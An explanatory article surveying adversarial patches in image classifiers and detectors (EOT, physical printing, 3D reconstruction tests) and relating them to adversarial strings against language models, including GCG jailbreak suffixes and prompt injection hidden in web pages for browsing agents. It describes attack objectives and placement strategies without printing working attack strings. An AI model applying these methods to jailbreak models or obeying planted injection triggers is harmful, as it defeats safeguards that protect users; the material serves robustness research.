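# What text attacks can learn from location-invariant adversarial patches in vision

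## What are adversarial patches, jailbreak strings and certificates?

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker controls completely and has optimised to make a vision model give the wrong output. The text counterpart, an adversarial string, is a short sequence of tokens, usually gibberish to a human reader, that changes what a language model writes when added to other text. The best-known patch dates from 2017, and the best-known method for finding strings from 2023. Both build on an earlier discovery about image classifiers, networks that take in pixel values and return a label.

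### From faint changes to a visible patch

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a classifier labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label they had chosen. They minimised $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x+r)=l$, where $x$ is the image, $r$ the change, $f$ the classifier and $l$ the wrong label, and kept every pixel in its legal range. The changes they found were too small to see, and in one display the classifier labelled every altered picture "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise so strong that a person could hardly read them still left 51% correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong left none.

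Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the way networks add up their inputs. Much of a network's computation is summing inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If an attacker changes each of $n$ pixels by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes visibly. To find the right direction for each pixel, they used the gradient, which gives the rate at which the classifier's error changes as that pixel changes. OpenAI illustrates the result with their picture of a panda, which the classifier confidently labels a "gibbon" after a small calculated change. The weakness did not go away with the early networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer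 from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

It is hard to make a faint change to every pixel in the physical world, because the attacker would have to alter the whole scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead changed only a small region, but let its pixels take any value. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the network classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster pasted into test images did much worse, so the sticker did not work simply by looking like a toaster. They had optimised it to succeed on average over many random images, positions, sizes and angles, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

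Brown and colleagues point out that a patch meant for any image and any place must be much larger than an attack on one known image. In attacks on known images, other researchers had fooled a classifier on most 32-by-32 pictures by changing a single pixel in each. The toaster sticker was also a targeted attack, meaning that the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, and Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) rate it as easier in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*.

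### How a language model receives text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives them as a sequence and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

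The user's message is only part of that sequence. A chat program wraps it in a chat template, which contains markers for who is speaking, often some standing instructions from the developer at the front, and a few fixed tokens at the back that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Those last few tokens come between a string typed at the very end of the message and the reply. When Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, blocked the flow of information from an adversarial string to those tokens, previously successful attacks consistently failed.

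### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model answer such a request anyway. In a prompt injection, the user is typically the victim. A third party plants instructions in a web page, e-mail or file, and the model carries them out when it processes that text for the user.

Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, trace prompt injection to the lack of any firm line between instructions and data. Both arrive as tokens in one sequence, and the model has to work out from context which is which. They divide the planted text into a payload, the command that the attacker wants carried out, and an execution trigger, the string that gets the model to treat the payload as a command. (They call the third-party case "indirect" injection. "Direct" injection is their term for an attacker who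 types into the application himself.)

A jailbreaker writes the whole message and can put the string wherever it works best, but an injector controls only one stretch of somebody else's prompt, usually without knowing what surrounds it. The application may also cut the document into chunks before the model receives any of it. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) worked under some of these constraints. They hid strings in the code of web pages to be used by a browsing agent built on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with page text and instructions both before and after the string. With one string for each of five sites, the agent took the attacker's chosen action on at least 83% of 200 different user requests.

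### How GCG finds a string

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is no such thing as a slightly different token. This held up automatic attacks on chat models until Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The method needs a score to improve, and theirs is the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y^\star \mid x),$$

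where $x$ is the full prompt including the string and $y^\star$ is an affirmative opening, a first phrase that agrees to help and restates the request. The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin that way and rises as the opening becomes less likely. The attacker does not specify the rest of the answer. The bet is that a model which has begun to comply will carry on. Restating the request matters too, because a string that merely changed the subject to something harmless could also get a cheerful "sure".

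Each round of GCG starts by using the gradient to estimate how much the loss would fall if a given vocabulary token replaced the one at each position in the string. The estimate is rough because gradients describe small steps and swapping a token is a jump, so GCG uses it only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlist, keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss, and starts again. AutoPrompt, an older method, is nearly identical but picks a single position before comparing swaps. This small difference had a large effect when the task was to make Llama 2 produce an exact harmful text, with AutoPrompt succeeding in 3% of cases and GCG in 57%.

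Zou and colleagues searched for one string that works on many requests by adding up the losses over all of them. Other researchers still build on their method, GCG, and try to improve it. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that an averaged loss favours strings that do well on the easy requests, and they change how the search selects candidates.

### Access, transfer and success rates

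GCG needs gradients, so the attacker must have the model's weights, which is called white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *SALSA* (2026) describes several black-box methods for text. Some rewrite a prompt based on the model's replies, and others evolve prompts by genetic search.

An attacker who lacks the necessary access to one model can build the attack on another and then use it on the first. If the attack still works, it transfers. Szegedy and colleagues already saw this between image networks trained on different data. Results in text are mixed. Johnson and colleagues' web-page strings failed on the two other models they tried. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found that transfer can run in one direction only. Strings optimised on Llama 2 worked on the open model Vicuna for up to 73% of requests, counting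 the better of two placements, while strings optimised on Vicuna never worked on Llama 2.

All these percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the attack produces the intended output. This is easy to count for a classifier, but for a chat model somebody has to decide whether a reply counts as harmful compliance, and the rules differ. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "illegal", and counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of them. Under this rule, a nonsense reply is a success, and a fully compliant answer that includes the word "illegal" is a failure. Eddoubi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the replies, and Ben-Tov and colleagues used a classifier trained to grade them.

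The success rate also depends on the number of tries. In the 2023 experiments of Zou and colleagues, a single string worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29.1% of requests to GPT-4. When they counted a request as broken if any of several strings worked, the figures rose to 86.6% and 46.9%. Claude 2 stayed at about 2% either way. Those models are long out of date, but how tries are counted still matters.

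### What a certificate adds

A low attack success rate may only mean that nobody has attacked hard enough. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained an image classifier on pictures with adversarial patches in random places. The classifier seemed fairly robust, with an error rate of 16.4% under a short attack. When they ran the same attack for a hundred times as many optimisation steps, the error rate rose to 57.2%.

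A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated size and type can change the output on a given input, whatever the attacker's skill or computing budget. A proof against patches of one size does not cover larger ones. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have such a proof. Strong guarantees can be hard to get. In 2020, Rao and colleagues judged the patch certificates then available too weak for many practical uses, even against patches of 2 by 2 or 5 by 5 pixels.

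### Universal, location-invariant, location-optimised

People often run together three properties of an attack that have little to do with one another.

An attack is universal if one patch or string works on many different inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one faint pattern for each of six image networks. The patterns changed the label on 78% to 94% of pictures that weren't used to compute them. Each pattern covers the entire image, so it can't be moved to another location. In text, Zou and colleagues optimised a GCG string on 25 harmful requests to Llama 2. The string, always placed at the end of the request, then worked on 84% of 100 new ones.

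A location-invariant attack is one fixed patch or string that works at many places in the input. The toaster patch qualifies because Brown and colleagues measured its success at random positions in random images. "Invariant" slightly overstates this, since an average over positions can hide a corner where the patch fails. Eddoubi and colleagues tested this for text by moving finished strings between the end and the front of a request, and found that success varied with position.

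Location-optimised attacks instead search for the best place in each input. The attack by Rao and colleagues tries shifting the patch a little up, down, left and right at every step, and takes the shift that works best against the classifier. On German traffic signs, an ordinary classifier had an error rate of 12.5% with the patch in a fixed spot near one corner, 95.4% with random spots and 98.8% with the search. The random figure somewhat overstates how well random placement works, because an image counted as an error if any of 33 attempts succeeded, which is already a crude search over places. In text, *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scores every possible insertion point in a given prompt by how much attention the model gives a token placed there, then divides the adversarial tokens among the points according to those scores.

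Showing that an attack works across inputs does not show that it works across locations. Johnson and colleagues' web-page strings were universal over user requests, but each was made for a chosen spot on its page. Rao and colleagues fitted both the content and the position of each patch to a single image.

### Replacement and insertion

There is a formal difference between the two kinds of attack that no choice of method removes. Rao and colleagues write the attacked image as

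$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta,$$

where $\delta$ holds the patch's pixel values, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask $m$ is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. The patch overwrites what was underneath. An 8-by-8 patch on a 32-by-32 image destroys 64 pixels, and the other 960 keep both their values and their coordinates. The image is the same size as before.

Inserting text into a prompt doesn't overwrite any of it. Jeong and colleagues define the slots of a prompt with $L$ tokens as the $L+1$ positions before, between and after them. Inserting $k$ tokens into one slot makes the prompt $L+k$ tokens long and pushes everything after that slot back by $k$ places. For example, if each word of "Please summarise this page" is one token, inserting three tokens after "summarise" moves "this" from third place to sixth, and the template tokens at the end move back too.

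The number of possible placements also differs between images and text. An 8-by-8 patch fits into a 32-by-32 image in 625 positions. A single block of text can go into any of $L+1$ slots, so a ten-token request has eleven. But a text attacker can also scatter the tokens. Twenty adversarial tokens can be distributed over those eleven slots in about 30 million ways, not counting the choice of tokens.

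## How does optimising over transformations make a patch work anywhere?

Attackers computed each of the earliest adversarial examples for one exact grid of pixels, and slightly moving or enlarging the image often made the attack fail. Some researchers concluded that such attacks posed little danger to systems with moving cameras.

### Attacks that a small movement undoes

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested three classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each photograph, they looked for the smallest change that would push the right label out of a network's top five guesses. On one network, AlexNet, this cut accuracy from 78.4% to 0.5%. Cropping the altered photographs to the object and resizing the crop to fill the network's input brought accuracy back up to 78.0%. Removing the cluttered background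 doesn't explain this recovery, because when they computed the change on an already cropped object, a small shift of the crop raised accuracy from 1.8% to 76.8%.

Their explanation has to do with training. Training photographs contain objects at many positions and sizes, so a network learns to recognise a dog in the corner as well as a dog in the middle. They contain no adversarial patterns, so nothing in training makes the effect of such a pattern survive the same movement. Near a given photograph, Luo and colleagues approximate the network's score for the right label as a weighted sum of pixels. After a crop $T$ the score splits into two parts,

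$$w\cdot T(x) + w\cdot T(r),$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $r$ the adversarial change and $w$ the weights. The crop leaves the first part roughly as it was and shrinks the second. To fool the network again, the change had to be about five to eight times larger.

Two years later Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested the objection on road signs. They printed pictures of stop signs on A4 paper, some of them adversarially altered, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector, which is a network that finds the objects in a scene and draws a box around each. They measured a "destruction rate", the share of altered pictures that fooled the model as digital files but no longer did after being printed and photographed. For one attack on YOLO, this rate was 32% at the shorter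 distance and 86% at the longer one. But a coarser pattern, made against a traffic-sign classifier, worked better from further away, with a destruction rate of 70% at the shorter distance and only 22% at the longer one. Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance.

They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, YOLO labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in the rest. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over its frames would still stop.

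The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. All three attack methods also optimise for one fixed image, so the experiments only test attacks that don't account for movement. Lu and colleagues saw this gap. They asked whether anyone could build examples that are "adversarial for many or most viewing conditions", and thought that if not, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity.

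### Optimising for the average view

About a week later, Athalye (2017) replied in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website. He agreed that ordinary adversarial examples break easily. He had altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". He then included random rescaling in the optimisation and got a picture that fooled the classifier at every scale he wanted.

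This is expectation over transformation. An ordinary targeted attack looks for an image $x'$ close to the original $x$ that makes the attacker's label $y_t$ as probable as possible. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replaced that probability with an average over views. In the paper's final version, which Athalye wrote with Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok, the problem is

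$$\arg\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]<\epsilon .$$

Here $T$ is the attacker's chosen probability distribution over transformations such as random zooms and rotations, $t$ is one draw from it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over draws. The constraint keeps the altered image close to the original, measuring the distance $d$ after the transformation, where a viewer would notice it. This makes most sense for solid objects, where $x'$ is the colouring of a surface and $t$ covers everything between that surface and the finished picture, including camera position and lighting. In practice the attacker replaces the hard limit with a penalty for average distance, measured in a colour space designed so that distances roughly match how different colours look to people (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues,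 *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

The attacker can't compute an average over every possible view, but can estimate it. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a small random sample of views is enough to choose each step:

1. Draw some transformations at random from $T$ and apply each to the current image.
2. Run the classifier on the results, and trace each gradient back through its transformation to the pixels of the untransformed image.
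3. Average these gradients, change the image slightly in that direction, and start again with fresh draws.

Drawing new random transformations at each optimisation step matters. Athalye and Sutskever tried to make a cat picture pass for an oil filter at every zoom between 1× and 5×. The ordinary attack worked only at 1×. An attack optimised for five fixed zooms (1×, 2×, 3×, 4× and 5×) worked at those zooms but not between them. An attack optimised with new random zooms at each step worked over the whole range.

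A fixed set of views can still be enough if it is varied. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) optimised black and white stickers for a stop sign using photographs of real signs taken under different conditions. The stickers produced the attackers' chosen label in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving vehicle. That method needs many photographs for every new object, while EOT can generate its views by computer.

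### How well the averaged attack worked

Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 flat adversarial images, optimising each over random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling by factors from 0.9 to 1.4, shifts to any position within the frame, small changes in brightness, and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of the random views of an image. For 200 computer-rendered 3D objects, which could be turned to face any direction, the average was 83.4%.

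They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. Because the printer reproduced colours badly, they had added random colour errors to the distribution of transformations. They had also added lighting changes that could halve or double the brightness.

These last two figures are success rates on one set of photographs, taken while walking around the objects and moving them, so other viewpoints could give different numbers. The figures also understate the attack's effect, because in most of the photographs where it missed its chosen label, the classifier still didn't recognise the object. For example, it classified the turtle as a revolver or a holster, and the baseball as coffee.

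This settled the general question that Lu and colleagues had raised, since one object could fool a network from many viewpoints. It didn't settle their case of the car, because the printed objects fooled a classifier, not a detector, and the simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units. In December 2017, though, three of the same researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, reported a successful attack on YOLO and a second detector in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. The attack also worked with physical objects, although the perturbations had to be large.

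### From altered objects to a patch

The turtle is adversarial from many sides, but it is still one particular turtle. A patch also has to work on pictures that the attacker has never seen. Success across pictures doesn't bring success across views with it. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that the faint universal patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which fool a network on most images, are not inherently robust to transformations either. For their toaster sticker, Brown and colleagues therefore averaged over both:

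$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log P(y_t\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

Each draw now has three random parts: a training photograph $x$, a rotation and size $t$, and a location $l$. The operator $A$ transforms the patch $p$ and pastes it into the photograph at that location, and $y_t$ is again the attacker's label, here "toaster". Wiyatno and colleagues write the pasting out with a mask $m(l)$, much as Rao and colleagues do for a patch on a single image:

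$$A(p,x,l,t)=t(m(l)\odot p)+t(1-m(l))\odot x .$$

The difference is that here the mask and the photograph change at every draw while $p$ stays the same.

The attack changes only the pixels of $p$, which makes the patch movable. In one draw, a given patch pixel may land on grass near the top left of a photograph, and in the next, on a shirt near the bottom. The attack averages the gradients across these placements, so adjustments that help only against grass, or only near the top left, tend to cancel out, while adjustments that help nearly everywhere add up. The averaging doesn't explain why patterns that work nearly everywhere exist. Brown and colleagues suspect that such a patch is more salient to the network than real objects are.

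The objective doesn't limit how strange the patch can look. An attacker can disguise the patch, for instance by requiring every pixel to stay within $\epsilon$ of a harmless-looking starting image. Brown and colleagues made a tie-dye patch shaped like a peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness.

They compared four things to paste into a picture:

- a patch optimised on one classifier and tested on that classifier
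- a patch optimised on five ImageNet classifiers together, scored by its average success over the five
- a patch optimised on four of the classifiers and tested on the fifth, which the attack had not used
- an ordinary picture of a toaster.

For each patch size, the researchers pasted the patch at random locations in 400 random test images. The patches did far better than the control, a picture of a toaster. The test on the fifth classifier is the hardest of the patch tests because the attacker has to rely on different networks sharing a weakness. However, all five classifiers had learned from the same kind of photographs. A printed patch had some effect on a commercial recognition app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

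With 400 trials, the standard error of a success rate is at most 2.5 percentage points, so the averages are fairly precise. But each one averages over both images and locations, so it can't show whether success depends on location. A patch that succeeds in 80% of trials might have an 80% chance at every location, or it might always succeed over four fifths of the picture and never in the remaining fifth.

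The sticker had at least one known limit. Brown and colleagues printed a copy in their paper for readers to cut out, and advised keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

### A good average can hide a bad place

To see what the objective rewards, suppose a patch can lie in only four places. The table shows made-up values for the probability that the classifier gives to the target label at each place. It also counts the places where the attack succeeds, assuming that some other label has a higher probability wherever the target label's value is low.

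| Patch | Target probability at the four places | Mean log-probability | Lowest probability | Successful places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | −2.25 | 0.05 | 1 of 4 |
| B | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.60 | 4 of 4 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.20 | −0.44 | 0.20 | 3 of 4 |

EOT maximises the mean log-probability, so it rightly rejects A, the sort of patch that an attack on one fixed place might produce. But it ranks C above B, even though B succeeds everywhere and C fails in one place, because C's extra confidence at its three good places raises its mean. A probability of 0.60 was already enough to win at those places. A patch with a good average can therefore still fail at any particular place.

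The logarithm gives some protection because it penalises very low probabilities heavily. If the probability at C's weak place fell below about 0.15, B would score higher. A plain average of the probabilities would rank C higher even if that place fell to zero. The protection weakens as the number of places grows, since each place then counts for less. Suppose an 8-by-8 patch in a 32-by-32 image has a target probability of 0.95 at 624 of its 625 positions and $10^{-100}$ at the last. Its mean log-probability is about −0.42, which is still higher than the −0.51 of a patch with a probability of 0.60 everywhere.

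An attacker who needs success everywhere can optimise for the worst case instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, minimise the largest loss over a list of transformations:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{i}\ F_i(\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the adversarial change and $F_i$ is the attack's loss under transformation $i$. Their method gives each transformation a weight. After every step on $\delta$, it shifts weight towards the transformations under which the attack is doing badly. A penalty stops all the weight from going to a single one. If the penalty is made extremely strong, the weights stay equal and the method becomes EOT.

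One test of this used faint changes to whole images, not patches, on small pictures from CIFAR-10. Each picture came in six versions: the original, two mirror images, a crop, and two changes of brightness or contrast. Against one classifier, the averaging attack succeeded on 85.1% of all versions, but it succeeded on all six versions for only 55.9% of pictures. If failures had been spread at random, the all-six rate would have been about 38%, so some failures must cluster on the same pictures. The worst-case attack raised the all-six rate to 60.0% without lowering the average. On three other classifiers, it gained between five and seven percentage points.

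That is a modest gain, and the classifier still got at least one version right for two fifths of the pictures. Perhaps no change of the permitted size works on all six versions of those pictures, or perhaps one exists and the search did not find it. In other tests, a single change had to work on ten different images. The averaging attack fooled the GoogLeNet classifier on 59.0% of the images, but on all ten in only 0.4% of the groups. The worst-case attack raised success on whole groups to 2.4% but lowered success on individual images to 45.5%.

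Whether the average or the worst case is the better goal depends on who chooses the location. An attacker who can put a sticker anywhere needs only one good spot, but one who can't control where it ends up has to care about the bad spots too. In text, there can be few enough positions to check them all. For a ten-token request, an attacker could try a string in all eleven positions at every optimisation step and improve it for the position where it works worst, instead of sampling positions.

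### What invariance costs

Each transformation that an attacker adds to the distribution is another constraint that the same pixels must satisfy. Athalye and colleagues report that wider distributions generally need larger perturbations. Making a picture robust to rotations of up to 30 degrees takes less change than making it robust to rotation, shifting and rescaling together, and solid objects generally need more change than flat pictures. They also think that a more accurate printer would have let them make smaller changes to the turtle and the baseball. At the extreme, the task becomes impossible, because no image can stay adversarial under a "transformation" that replaces every pixel with a random value.

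A patch needs more area to work at any location, because its pixels can already take any value. Brown and colleagues compare patches with attacks that change a single pixel, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. An attacker fits a one-pixel change to one known image and one model, and any wrong label counts as a success. The patch has to produce one chosen label on unknown images, at unknown sizes and angles, and in the hardest test on an unknown network. Any of these differences could account for much of the difference in size.

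Athalye and colleagues say that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the distribution the attacker chose. Their own distribution only crudely approximated real cameras and lighting, but it happened to be good enough for the turtle.

Sampling adds a cost in computation. Each step uses a few random views, so the gradient is a noisy estimate of the true one. In the standard analysis for smooth, convex problems, the error after $N$ steps shrinks in proportion to

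$$\frac{1}{N}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the gradient varies from draw to draw. Neural networks don't meet those conditions, but Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that noisier gradients did go with weaker attacks. They attacked a classifier that randomly transforms several copies of every input and averages its outputs over the copies. The usual EOT attack brought accuracy down from 89% to 71%, which makes the classifier look quite robust. Their improved attack brought it down to 6%.

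EOT computes a loss for each view and then averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues got part of their improvement by averaging the network's raw scores over the views first and then computing one loss, which gave steadier gradients. They also used a better optimiser and changed how gradients flow back through the network. With the better optimiser but not the new loss, the attack reduced accuracy only to 23%.

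Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm suits a target that itself averages over many views before it answers. It suits a patch less well if the camera takes a single picture, because places where the patch works well can make up for one where it fails. In the four-place example, the logarithm of the average probability is −0.27 for C and −0.51 for B, so C's lead over B grows from 0.07 to 0.24. The search also remains long despite the steadier gradient. Even the improved attack needed more than a thousand steps before the classifier's accuracy levelled off, whereas ten are usually enough against a classifier with no randomness.

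## How well do patches survive in real scenes?

Real scenes vary in more ways than an attacker simulates for EOT. Since 2017, researchers have printed patches and filmed them to measure how much of the simulated success remains. The results range from almost complete success to almost complete failure, sometimes for the same patch at two distances.

### From the file to the camera

An optimised patch is a grid of exact pixel values. A printer can't reproduce all of those colours, and the lighting and the camera's lens, sensor and image processing alter the patch further. From further away, the patch covers fewer pixels, so neighbouring colours blend. This blending removes fine patterns and so weakens the attack (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*). From the side, the patch looks narrower, and a curved surface or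 an arm may hide part of it.

Attackers deal with some of this by adding terms to the quantity they minimise. Sharif and colleagues introduced two such terms in 2016, for printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. One is total variation,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p)=\sum_{k}\sqrt{v_k^2+h_k^2},$$

where the sum runs over the pixels $k$ of the patch $p$, $v_k$ is the difference in value between pixel $k$ and the next one vertically, and $h_k$ is the difference between it and the next one horizontally. The total is small when neighbouring pixels are similar, so penalising it gives smoother patches, which lose less when a camera blurs them. The other is the non-printability score (NPS), which penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. A typical full objective comes from Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, who tried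 to hide cars from a detector for aerial images. For each training image they minimise

$$L(p)=\max(S)+\delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(p)+\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(p).$$

Here $S$ is the set of objectness scores, which give the detector's confidence that each place contains an object, and $\delta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights of printability and smoothness. Training also rotates, rescales and recolours the patch at random, as in EOT.

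### Pasted, photographed and simulated patches

The simplest test is to paste a patch into photographs digitally. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, optimised ten patches, each against three networks at once, and pasted every patch into 5,000 photographs at random angles and positions. On SqueezeNet, the most vulnerable of the three networks, the patches produced the attackers' chosen label 61% of the time. On three ordinary networks that the attack had not used, the rate was between 2% and 11%. The accuracy of GoogLeNet, one of those three, still fell from 69.7% to 46.9%, mostly because it gave wrong labels other than the one the attackers wanted. The random positions excluded the borders of the picture, so the dataset doesn't test whether the patches work at the edge.

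Tests with pasted patches can also be misleading about where to put a patch. When Woo and Lee pasted patches on the ground around a car, the detector's objectness score fell by 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for a patch on the roof. But the roof worked better in results they report from earlier work, which used printed patches filmed from about 40 metres up. With a parked car in direct sun, the roof patches lowered the score by 75% and 71% in two sets of measurements, while the patches around the car lowered it by 57% and 25%. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being more consistently visible.

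In their digital tests, a random, unoptimised pattern pasted on the roof as a control cut the detector's average precision (a standard measure of detection quality) from 56% to 20%. The optimised roof patch cut it to 6%. Much of the drop therefore came from covering the roof with something unusual.

Photographs of real prints avoid the problems of pasting. The APRICOT dataset (Braunegg and colleagues, 2020) has about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken at varied distances and angles and in varied light. But each photograph records one camera position, which can't be changed afterwards. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) instead starts with 14,651 real images of road signs and uses software to draw a patch onto each sign, matching its angle and lighting. Existing attacks failed on most of the images. Success rates on a simplified, synthetic version of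 the benchmark correlated poorly with those on the realistic version.

Driving simulators such as CARLA offer full control over the camera, weather and traffic, but their scenes are artificial and may not resemble any place where someone would put up a patch.

### Rebuilding a real scene around a fixed patch

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, try to combine a real scene with a freely movable camera. They photograph an object from many sides without a patch and reconstruct the scene by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents it as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs in space. A program can then render the scene from new camera positions. They choose one picture, the anchor view, and use an existing attack to optimise a patch for it.

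The hard part is getting the patch from that one picture into the three-dimensional scene. Many arrangements of blobs, such as a coloured sheet floating in front of the object, look right from the anchor view but wrong from everywhere else. Yuan and Zhang recolour the blobs already on the object's surface without moving them, which preserves its shape. They add new blobs to carry the patch's fine detail, start them on a plane fitted to the surface, and limit how far they can drift from it. In the anchor view, the optimisation matches the attacked picture inside the patch area and the clean scene outside it. Other viewpoints have no attacked picture to match, so there it only penalises changes outside the area where the patch should appear.

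After that the patch stays fixed and only the camera changes. Let $\theta$ stand for one set of viewing conditions, made up of the camera's direction, its position relative to the object and its lens settings, and let $S(\theta)=1$ if the attack succeeds under them. The operational envelope is

$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\},$$

where $\Theta$ is the full range of conditions under test. An attack success rate only gives the share of sampled conditions that lie inside the envelope, and it changes if the researcher samples different ones.

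To check the method, Yuan and Zhang printed patches, stuck them on seven objects (three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder) and photographed each object from about 300 positions. They rendered the same views from the reconstruction. For comparison, they also warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto a render of the clean scene. The printed patches succeeded in 45.26% of views, the reconstructed ones in 45.96% and the pasted ones in 51.72%. Taking agreement as 100% minus the gap in percentage points, they report 99.30% for the reconstruction and 93.54% for pasting. Both figures compare averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The breakdown by distance and angle shows that they do:

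| Distance | Angle from the front | Printed patch | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
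| over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |

In close views from the side, pasting predicts a 60% success rate, but the printed patch almost never succeeded. Yuan and Zhang explain that pasting treats the patch as a flat overlay, so it can keep much of its front-facing appearance at angles where a real patch would be partly hidden or too small. But between one and three metres, the printed patches did best at steep angles of more than 45 degrees. The groups may contain different mixtures of the seven objects, so the table doesn't separate the effect of angle from that of the object.

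Beyond three metres, *AdvScene* overestimates success by about 15 to 17 points, and pasting is more accurate. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small reconstruction errors matter more when the object covers few pixels, and they base their main conclusions on shorter distances.

### Where success stops, and what extends it

They then applied the method to 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs, recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. For each scene they varied nine viewing conditions one at a time, which gave 2,457 views of the same fixed patch.

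Patches meant to produce a chosen label worked best near the anchor view. Even though the attack used EOT, success dropped sharply when the camera turned or moved around the object, when the distance changed, or when the object shifted within the frame. These movements change the patch's size, shape or position in the image. Tilting the camera sideways reduced success less, because the patch keeps its size and stays on the same part of the object.

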